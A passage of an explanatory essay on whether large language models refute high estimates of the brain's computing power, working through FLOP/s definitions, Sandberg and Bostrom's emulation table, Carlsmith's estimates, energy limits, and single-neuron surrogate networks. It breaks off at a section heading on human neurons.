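# Do large language models refute high estimates of the brain's computing power?

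## What does it mean to give the brain a number of FLOP/s?

Estimates of the brain's computing power try to express, in the units engineers use for computers, how much computation it would take to do what a human brain does. Researchers have published such figures for decades, and they disagree wildly. Many fall between 10^12 and 10^17 operations per second. Others run from 10^18 to 10^25, partly because single neurons turn out to behave in complicated ways, and any figure in that upper range counts below as a high brain estimate. (10^18 is a 1 followed by eighteen zeros; each step of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or an "order of magnitude".)

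Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. They now write prose and software and solve mathematical problems, and a single running copy uses far less computation than the high estimates for the brain. Whether this shows that the high estimates were wrong depends on what they were meant to measure, and people have meant quite different things by them.

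### Amounts and rates

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOPs measure an amount of work, and FLOP/s is the number of those operations per second. Comparing the two is like comparing a distance with a speed, an easy mistake to make because the abbreviations look so alike.

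GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Dividing that amount by an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain gives 3 × 10^8 seconds, or a little under ten years. This is how long a brain working at that rate would take to do as much computation as GPT-3's training, not how many times more computing power GPT-3 needs than a person. At 10^21 FLOP/s the brain would take five minutes, and at 10^25 FLOP/s about a thirtieth of a second.

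It does make sense to compare the brain's rate with a model's rate, or the brain's total with a model's total. Running the finished GPT-3 takes somewhat less than 10^12 FLOP per token (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word), so a copy that writes ten tokens a second runs at under 10^13 FLOP/s. To compare totals, a commenter under *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests multiplying the brain's rate by roughly a billion seconds, about 31 years, and comparing the result with the computation used to train a model. A rate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's total, and a rate of 10^21 FLOP/s gives 10^30 FLOP. The commenter was answering the idea that the brain's real training was evolution, which would make the brain's total higher still.

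An estimate in FLOP/s also measures only arithmetic, and assumes that the machine can store the information it needs and move it around fast enough. If it can't, its arithmetic units sit idle. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the connections between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, and that raw processing power is a lesser problem.

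### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It receives most of its input through dendrites, which are branches extending from the cell body, and sends its output down a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron "fires", sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along the axon to the synapses. These are the junctions where the axon's branches meet other neurons, usually at their dendrites. There the spike can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. A synapse's weight is the typical size of that push. Experience changes the weights, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning and memory to these changes.

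The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men aged between 50 and 71, which a group led by Suzana Herculano-Houzel analysed in 2009. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and points to a later count of five elderly women with an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the familiar figure, although his own laboratory made the later count. The statistical dispute is fair, but it concerns less than a factor of two, while high estimates of the brain's FLOP/s span a factor of ten million.

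Synapse counts are less precise. The fullest investigation of the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts. He assumes 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in total. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 for each neuron of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and a total of 1.5 × 10^14, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

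People most often get the average firing rate wrong. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of 10 or even 100. But recording equipment picks up the neurons that fire often and misses those that rarely fire, which may be 90 percent of the total. In *Neuron firing rates in humans*, AI Impacts, a research group that works on forecasting AI, calculates the rate from energy use instead. Spikes use energy, and the cortex's energy supply allows an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. For the whole brain, AI Impacts guesses 0.1 to 2, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1.

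Multiplying the number of synapses by that rate gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. This is a count of biological events that has not yet been converted into FLOPs.

The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so an estimate of its FLOP/s depends on how much arithmetic we assign to each event. With the same synapse counts, different choices give very different estimates. If a spike's arrival matters only because it adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, each arrival counts as one addition, and the estimate is 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Counting a hundred FLOP per arrival, to cover how the effect rises and fades and some of the processes involved in learning, raises the top of the range to 10^17. If a model must instead update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, even one FLOP per update gives 10^17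 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith assumes only that enough FLOPs could do the brain's tasks, and says explicitly that his figures do not require the brain to perform anything resembling FLOPs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP/s as a central value but treats the "brain-equivalent" as a reference unit, and does not claim that this much digital computation would reproduce a human mind. It also says that the underlying question "has no canonical answer", which seems right because there are several different questions involved.

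### Four claims that share one number

Someone who puts the brain at X FLOP/s may be making any of four claims:

- The simulation claim: reproducing the brain's physical processes, at a stated level of detail, costs X FLOP/s.
- The brain-use claim: the brain's own performance relies on computation equivalent to X FLOP/s.
- The task claim: any machine that does what people do needs X FLOP/s.
- The learning claim: any machine that learns as people do, from similar experience, needs X FLOP/s.

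A simulation claim can differ greatly from the other kinds of claims, as the 6502 microprocessor shows. This 1970s chip ran at about a million cycles per second. Carlsmith describes a project that simulated it transistor by transistor on a modern computer running at about a billion cycles per second. The simulated chip ran at only about a thousand. Matching the original's speed would have required a computer with roughly a million times its clock speed. So a very large figure is correct for simulating the 6502 this way, but it would be a mistake to infer that the chip itself did that much computation.

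Carlsmith's example of a more recent chip is closer to what people do when they estimate the brain's computing power. The V100, a processor common in AI work when he was writing, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. An investigator who had no idea how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high even though the transistor count and clock speed were correct. Counting ion channels or proteins in a neuron may be a similar error, but Carlsmith adds that an investigator in this position can also undershoot by choosing a level of description that misses something the system depends on.

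Multiplication shows that a large brain-use claim can be true while the matching task claim is false. A person who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes and a good deal of energy, but a computer needs only one FLOP. The example is unfair because evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication. Recognising food or a predator would be a better test of its efficiency. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. If so, the brain-use claim and the task claim are either both true or both false for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this important point.

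The learning claim is about how a system comes to be able to do a task. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The finished program shows that a machine can play superb Go with a certain amount of computing power. It doesn't show whether any machine could learn to play that well from the few thousand games a human player plays, or how much computing power that would take. So the task claim could be false at some value of X while the learning claim was true at the same value.

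The claims support one another, but only in one direction. If every machine that does what people do needs X FLOP/s, then the brain must rely on the equivalent of at least X, and a simulation detailed enough to work in the same way would need at least X too. The same follows if the learning claim is true. But a machine that did everything people do with less than X FLOP/s would refute the task claim and still leave open whether the brain does the same things in a way that takes more computation.

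Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on one person's diary to illustrate the difference between matching what a brain produces and reproducing how it does so. They call the first "simulation" and the second "emulation", so the simulation claim is about what they call emulation. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The computation needed to run the diary model can't be used to estimate how much the emulation would need.

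The brain-use claim is the hardest of the four to make precise. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game Donkey Kong "the way the MOS 6502 does it". The answer depends on whether a copy must have the same transistors or only the same logic gates, and whether it may add numbers with a different circuit. He doubts that there is a single answer for the chip, let alone for the brain. One definition he finds promising is the FLOP/s required for the most demanding useful task that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get the system to do. This correctly gives 10^14 for a V100, but to apply it to a brain, one must first decide whether programming means teaching the person or adjusting the synapses directly. Claims about what the brain "really" computes remain somewhat vague, however careful the calculation.

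### Enough and required

It is also ambiguous what the FLOP/s must be enough to do, and the answer determines what evidence could count against an estimate. Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or writing a competent review of a scientific paper within a week. The definition does not include consciousness.

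He compares the problem to building a bridge. Someone wants to cross a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks, so they study the one existing bridge. If it is brick, they count the bricks. If it is steel, they work out how many bricks would do the same job. If the answer is 100,000, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but far fewer might also be enough, because studying one bridge does not show the fewest bricks a bridge could need.

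One working example can show that a given number of FLOP/s is enough, but showing that it is required means ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) notes that this asymmetry affects the whole investigation. It also shapes his conclusions. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 percent. He asks readers to hold both judgements lightly, and neither covers what it would take to find or train the software.

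If a high estimate of the brain's computing power means that 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match a person, a language model that does some of a person's work on 10^13 FLOP/s does not contradict it. The two conflict only if the estimate means that at least 10^21 FLOP/s is needed, and then only for the tasks the model performs. Language models do perform some human tasks with very little computation. Whether this counts against a high estimate depends first on which of the four claims the estimate expresses.

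## Where do the estimates from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s come from?

Both ends of this range come from one table in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report on what it would take to scan a particular person's brain and build a software model that behaves essentially as the original would. Their Oxford institute had held a two-day workshop on the idea in May 2007, with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology.

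Nobody at the workshop knew how much detail such a model needs. John Fiala, one of the participants, had proposed a set of levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted into eleven, from abstract information processing to quantum interactions between molecules. Their estimates of the computing power required range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows every molecule. In an informal poll, the participants' consensus was levels four to six, for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

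### Three levels of detail

Level four is a spiking neural network. It tracks when each neuron fires and how the state of each synapse changes. In most versions, the neuron is little more than a running total that triggers a spike at a threshold and then resets.

Level five, electrophysiology, adds the cell membrane's voltages, currents, ion concentrations, and ion channels, which are protein pores that let charged atoms through when open. Because the voltage varies along a dendrite, the program divides each neuron into short pieces called compartments, gives each one a single voltage, and connects them like segments of cable. Sandberg and Bostrom allow roughly one compartment per synapse, or about 10,000 per neuron.

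Level six, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment. Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, and metabolites are the small molecules that a cell makes and uses up.

Each estimate multiplies the number of things to update by the cost of one update and the number of updates per second:

| Level | Things to update | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Total in the table (FLOP/s) |
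|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 100 substances | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |

The factors in the first row multiply to 10^19, not the total given, a discrepancy that Carlsmith also noticed. In the second row, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^3 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment but then multiply by 10^4 steps per second, although a second has only 10^3 milliseconds. Elsewhere they put the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic equations for how ion channels produce a spike, at 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. That figure gives a total of about 10^21 for electrophysiology. An appendix to their report gives 1.2 × 10^18 for nearly the same simulation, apparently by treating the 1,200 FLOP as enough for a whole second.

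Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers "quite debatable" and reasonably said that exact values didn't matter for their purpose. But the inputs support a figure ten times lower than the 10^22 that people quote as the brain's computing power.

The arithmetic in the metabolome row is correct, but the estimate assumes that the program updates each of a hundred substances in every compartment 10,000 times a second. When Sandberg and Bostrom discuss the body's chemistry, however, they say that metabolite levels mostly change over seconds or longer. If that is also true inside neurons, a program could update most of the substances far less often, and the 10^25 FLOP/s estimate might fall by several orders of magnitude.

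A 2006 simulation gives a rough check on the middle figure. It ran 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal capacity of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds, which at full capacity comes to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or six million per synapse. Scaling up to a human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This overstates the arithmetic the simulation performed, since no program uses a machine's full capacity, but a more detailed model would need more, since these neurons had six compartments rather than 10,000. Something around 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s seems believable for this kind of simulation.

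### What the figures were for

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to forecast when brain emulation would become affordable. For each FLOP/s estimate, their table gives the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy that much computing power. For the spiking network, that year was 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. For the metabolome, it was 2044 or 2087. Rough estimates were good enough for this purpose because a factor of ten moved the date by only about five years.

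They were also asking about the first emulation rather than the most efficient one. The first people to build one would not know which details they could safely leave out, so they might have to include more than necessary. Two participants thought an early emulation might need to track proteins, at levels eight and nine, but most of a mature one could run at level four or five.

These estimates are cautious claims about what it takes to simulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom required the emulation of an individual to resemble that person's brain more than anyone else's and to keep most of their memories and skills, so a machine that could only do the person's job would not have qualified. They also listed the ability to fill a social role as a criterion, but set it aside as poorly understood. They did not argue that every machine capable of human work would need 10^18 FLOP/s, let alone 10^25.

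They acknowledged that a better algorithm may reduce even the computation needed for simulation. Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, had already devised a two-equation model of single neurons that uses 13 FLOP to simulate a millisecond, about a hundredth of what the Hodgkin-Huxley model uses. In his comparison, it reproduced 21 features of real neurons' firing, while Hodgkin-Huxley reproduced 19. However, the comparison covered only the cell body, not the dendrites or synapses.

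The poll is weak evidence that levels four to six are the right ones. Carlsmith points to strong selection effects, since people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are likely to think it can work. The thirteen participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank include an economist and several philosophers. The whole project also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail a summary of the finer processes is enough. Lasers have this property, so engineers can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but turbulent water does not. Whether the brain has it, and at what level, was an open question that a poll could not settle.

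### Carlsmith's lower range

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, so he could ignore any process inside a cell that doesn't affect the signals it sends to other cells. His "mechanistic method" adds up the computing power needed for signalling between neurons, for learning, and for everything else that might carry information.

Most of the total comes from synapses. They receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second, and at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers a more detailed estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who counted 40 FLOP for how a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds and at least 10 more for learning.

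A program must also compute whether each neuron fires, and it may have to keep checking while nothing happens. Simulating 10^11 neurons takes 10^13 FLOP/s if each is modeled as the simple unit used in artificial neural networks and updated every 10 milliseconds. Izhikevich's model takes about 10^15. A Hodgkin-Huxley model that treats the whole neuron as one compartment takes about 10^17, which Carlsmith thinks is more than the task requires. Giving each neuron 10,000 compartments raises this to 10^21. Nearly all of the difference between the top of Carlsmith's range and the corrected electrophysiology figure therefore depends on whether the model must represent the dendrites in detail.

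Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals to add little. Many chemical messengers spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells at once, so they carry detailed information poorly. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of them take part in signalling, but by one estimate each uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. He thinks they would have to be surprisingly energy-efficient to do most of the brain's computing.

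These are his main reasons for judging that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is under 10 percent. He acknowledges that the ends of his range are "neither principled nor fully independent". He started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how many complications an allowance a hundred times larger would cover.

The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed partly because some started from simple models that had worked reasonably well and wanted a reason to add detail, while others started from the neuron's known complexity and wanted a reason to leave any of it out. Researchers can seldom give either reason, because they often do not know a circuit's function and so cannot test whether a simplified version still performs it. Carlsmith leans towards simpler models, partly because neighbouring neurons seem to duplicate one another's work. In one analysis,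 the activity of thousands of neurons in a local network varied along only about ten dimensions. A model of groups of neurons might therefore do as well as a model of each one, with much less computation.

### Counting spikes or counting milliseconds

Much of the difference between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s comes from how often a program updates each synapse, not from biology. If a synapse receives one spike per second, a program that updates it only when a spike arrives does one update per second, while a program that updates it every millisecond does 1,000. If the synapse receives one spike every ten seconds, the lower end of Carlsmith's range, the second program does 10,000 times as many updates as the first.

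For a brain with 10^15 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, the choice looks like this:

- One FLOP per spike costs 10^15 FLOP/s.
- One FLOP per synapse per millisecond costs 10^18 FLOP/s.
- Ten FLOP per synapse per millisecond, the budget in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, costs 10^19 FLOP/s.

Three of the four orders of magnitude come from the length of the program's time step. A step of 0.1 milliseconds, which more detailed models often use, would add another order of magnitude.

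Synapses often don't need such frequent updates. In many simple models a synapse's effect fades along a known curve, so the program can wait until the next spike and then calculate all the fading since the last one in a single step. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves describe such methods, and they give a formula for the computation needed by a simulation that updates every neuron at each fixed time step but updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 10^11 neurons, steps of a tenth of a millisecond, 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per neuron per second, the formula gives 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike deliveries each second. If each update or delivery takes ten FLOP, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of the 10^18 in their table.

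A program can save work in this way only if nothing important happens between spikes. If a synapse's internal chemistry keeps changing in ways that affect what the brain learns, and no formula can summarise the change, the program has to simulate it step by step. Carlsmith considers this one of the more likely ways his range could be too low. Direct electrical connections between neurons also pass current continuously, though they seem to be much rarer than chemical synapses.

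### Scaling up from the retina

Another way to reach a high estimate is to start with a part of the nervous system that researchers understand fairly well and scale up. The retina, at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain through about a million output neurons. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec took the retina's work to be detecting edges and motion. Based on his experience with robot vision, he estimated that a computer could do this work with 10^9 calculations per second, which he scaled up to about 10^14 for the whole brain.

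More recent artificial networks predict the spikes of the retina's output neurons, and they require far more computation. Carlsmith calculates 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per output neuron for two of them, or 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

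Carlsmith gives this little weight, because the researchers who built the networks were trying to predict spikes accurately and had not shown that smaller networks would fail. He also compares one of these retinal networks with an ordinary image classifier. The retinal network would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the spikes of 2,500 cells from a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. The classifier identifies objects in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, ten times a second, using about half as many FLOP/s. Since the classifier must detect edges along the way, the retinal network probably uses more computation than the retina's task requires.

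### What 20 watts allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum price for one kind of computing step. To erase a bit is to reset it to zero whatever it held before, so that two possible states become one. This lowers the entropy of the device, and the device must make up for it by releasing heat. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, puts the minimum at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

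1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Twenty watts, or 20 joules per second, is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. A 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, gives 1.6 × 10^22 for the same 20 watts because it uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure. The formula gives that energy if you use the base-ten logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so the lower limit of 7 × 10^21 is probably correct.

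If we also assume that each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Assuming only one bit favors high estimates, because a machine that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only a 32-bit answer erases 32 bits.

An estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s is therefore very hard to defend as a claim about how much computation the brain uses. It would take at least 30 kilowatts, 1,500 times the brain's power supply. The 10^28 FLOP/s that one proposal assigns to microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, would take at least 30 megawatts. The case against 10^22 FLOP/s is closer. That would take 30 watts, only 50% more than the brain has, but this assumes that all the energy goes into computation at the best efficiency physics permits.

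Real neurons seem to be nowhere near that efficient. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues, whom Carlsmith also cites, estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. If the whole brain were that wasteful, 20 watts would power roughly 10^14 to 10^17 elementary steps per second, which is close to Carlsmith's range, though the reasoning is entirely different. But cells use only about ten times the Landauer limit to assemble proteins, according to a 2017 analysis by Chris Kempes and colleagues. Someone defending a very high estimate of how much computation the brain uses would therefore do better to look for it in the cell's chemistry than in its spikes.

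None of this applies to estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. A simulation runs on a computer with its own power supply, and the arithmetic needed to describe a process can far exceed any computation that the process performs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that following every molecule in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s. At one bit erasure per FLOP, that simulation would use at least 3 × 10^22 watts, more than a billion times the power that all of humanity uses. The brain itself needs only 20 watts because its molecules move without any calculation of their paths.

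The same point also weakens the limit itself. The physics of a brain's parts might directly produce a result that a digital computer can reach only by arithmetic. In Sarpeshkar's example, two electrical currents add when they meet in a wire, while a digital chip needs a whole circuit to add two numbers. If neurons use many effects like this, the FLOP/s needed to reproduce what they do could exceed the number of bits they erase per second, and a high brain-use claim could still hold in the sense of "equivalent" computation. Noise restricts this gain, because digits finer than the noise carry no usable information. Carlsmith quotes one estimate that a neuron's voltage has only six or seven bits of precision.

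Reversible computing could also avoid most of the energy use that Landauer's principle requires, because the machine keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so erases very little. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but Sandberg and Bostrom reported that even the best of them used about a hundred times more energy than the theoretical minimum. Neurons seem poorly suited to reversible computing, because they use energy on every spike and then more to restore the ions that moved.

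Carlsmith says that the method is not airtight, although several of the experts he consulted were quite confident in it or in related arguments. He thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the method allows. Still, the method gives only a loose upper bound. The estimate of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from modelling single neurons falls below that bound, with a theoretical minimum power of six watts.

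## How does the complexity of one neuron lead to an estimate near 10^21 FLOP/s?

Artificial neural networks, including language models, consist of simple units that each multiply their inputs by learned weights, add up the results and apply a simple function to the total. Many models of the brain treat real neurons in much the same way, ignoring the shape of the dendrites as if every synapse sat at the same spot. Neuroscientists call such a model a point neuron. If real neurons do much more than add, the low estimates of the brain's computing power may leave out most of its computation.

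A group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has tried to measure how much computation a neuron does by training artificial networks, called surrogate networks here, to imitate single simulated neurons. The group's best-known surrogate needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and a brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, so imitating all of them this way would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This inference from the size of one neuron's surrogate to a high estimate for the whole brain is the single-neuron argument.

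### Why dendrites might compute

A dendrite's membrane leaks and stores charge, so nearby inputs can affect one another before they reach the cell body. Dendrites also contain ion channels that open when the voltage rises, and these can set off local spikes separate from those the neuron sends down its axon. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

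The most important channels for this argument are NMDA receptors. At a typical excitatory synapse, the chemical glutamate opens two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors pass a current that fades within a few milliseconds and doesn't depend on the voltage of the membrane. NMDA receptors pass a current that lasts for tens of milliseconds, but at resting voltage magnesium ions block almost all of it. The standard formula for the unblocked fraction, B, is

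B = 1 / (1 + [Mg] × e^(−γV) / 3.57),

where V is the local voltage in millivolts, [Mg] is the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre, and γ sets how steeply the block lifts as the voltage rises. With a concentration of 1 and a γ of 0.08, B is 0.6 percent at −80 millivolts, 13 percent at −40 and 42 percent at −20.

The effect of one synapse therefore depends on the recent activity of its neighbours. If enough synapses on the same stretch of dendrite are active within a few tens of milliseconds, their current raises the voltage, which unblocks more receptors and raises the voltage further, producing an NMDA spike. The same number of inputs scattered across the dendritic tree may not produce one. A point neuron can't represent this difference because its synapses have no locations.

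A large dendritic tree can produce many NMDA spikes at once. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, an earlier modelling study, proposed an index of complexity based on how many a neuron can generate simultaneously without their interfering with one another. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by members of the Jerusalem group and their collaborators (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025), gives about 25 for a human neuron in the upper layers of the cortex and 14 for the corresponding rat neuron. It also describes a dendrite in human cells that spikes when either of two input pathways is active but not when both are. A single point neuron cannot compute this function, called "exclusive or", although a small network of them can.

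It is less clear how much the brain depends on any of this. Carlsmith points out that many results come from tissue in a dish, and some effects may appear only with particular patterns of input.

### Training a network to imitate a neuron

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020, expanding on their 2019 preprint) uses an existing computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. This is a large cell with one long dendrite reaching towards the brain's surface and many shorter ones around the cell body. The model divides the dendrites into 639 compartments, each with up to a dozen kinds of ion channel. The researchers put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every compartment, making 1,278 inputs.

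They then fed the simulated cell random input spikes and recorded its response. The highest input rate was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike per second each and 2,000 inhibitory synapses receiving four each. The cell fired about once a second on average. An artificial network learned from these recordings to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and the voltage at its cell body, given only the recent input spikes.

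The group measured the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of real spikes detected against the share of spike-free milliseconds wrongly flagged, at each threshold for predicting a spike. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

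Four of the results show where the difficulty comes from. (A hidden layer is a layer of units between a network's input and its output.)

| Simulated neuron | Surrogate network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron with 100 synapses | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA currents | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA currents | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
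| Layer 5 cell with NMDA currents | Seven layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

A point neuron needs only a single artificial unit. Without NMDA currents, the layer 5 cell needs a network with one hidden layer. With NMDA currents, the group found no fully connected network that fit well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent activity at every millisecond, did fit well, but it needed seven layers. The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and adds that the network also did well on inputs quite unlike its training data.

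The comparison is imperfect because the cell received less current per input spike without NMDA currents, so the group had to send it more spikes to keep it firing once a second. Still, it is good evidence that NMDA receptors, rather than the cell's many other channels, account for most of the extra depth. A hidden layer of four units was enough for a single branch with only nine NMDA synapses, so the difficulty seems to come from many branches acting together.

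It is harder to judge how much accuracy the seven layers add. An AUC of 0.9911 means that the seven-layer network wrongly ranks about nine in a thousand pairs of a spiking and a quiet millisecond, while the one-layer network wrongly ranks 23. That is a real improvement, though the one-layer network also ranks most pairs correctly. At the threshold the group chose, the seven-layer network still predicts a spike in 0.2 percent of quiet milliseconds. A cell that fires once a second has 999 quiet milliseconds for each spike, so this comes to about two false alarms for every real spike. Some of these are near misses, since a prediction that is one millisecond early counts as an error.

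So imitating a layer 5 cell takes a seven-layer network only at a chosen standard of accuracy, and neuroscientists don't know what standard the brain requires. Beniaguev and colleagues also call the size of their network an upper bound, because a smaller one that their training did not find might do as well.

### From one cell to the whole brain

Beniaguev and colleagues did not multiply their result by the number of neurons in a brain. Carlsmith did, and the study's lead author told him that his figure for a single cell looked about right. The steps are:

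- The first layer reads 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds and feeds 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations.
- The other six layers each read 128 channels over 35 time steps and feed 128 more, which takes 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million.
- The total is about 9 million operations for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million.
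- A second has 1,000 milliseconds, and each multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, so one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
- For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The rounding makes little difference. With the unrounded count and 86 billion neurons, the answer is 1.6 × 10^21.

A point neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second needs about 1,000 FLOP/s to add up its inputs. The surrogate needs 20 million times as much. More than half of the surrogate's arithmetic happens in its first layer, which multiplies every input by a weight at every millisecond in the window, even though most inputs are zero because few synapses receive a spike in any one millisecond.

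The result is close to the 10^21 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs support for simulating the whole brain's electrophysiology, but the agreement is largely a coincidence. They assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, while the layer 5 cell model has 639. At their figure of 1,200 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, simulating that cell directly would take about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s, roughly a twenty-fifth of what the surrogate uses. The direct simulation surely needs more than this, because the cell has more kinds of channel than their figure allows for and may need shorter time steps. Still, the surrogate may not use fewer FLOPs than the simulation it imitates. Beniaguev and colleagues report that the surrogate runs several orders of magnitude faster, but some of that speed may come from such networks being well suited to graphics processors.

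The figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s estimates the computing power needed to reproduce the spikes and voltages of 10^11 simulated cells, each as demanding as a rat's layer 5 neuron, with this type of network and to this accuracy. To treat it as an estimate of the computing power the brain uses, one must also argue that the brain's performance relies on the details that make the cell hard to imitate.

The figure could also be too low. It leaves out learning, because the strengths of the simulated synapses never change. Carlsmith adds that a faithful model might need finer resolution in time and space, more biological detail than the layer 5 model contains, and other forms of signalling between cells. He calls the result interesting positive evidence for very high estimates, but gives it little weight on its own.

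### Human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons

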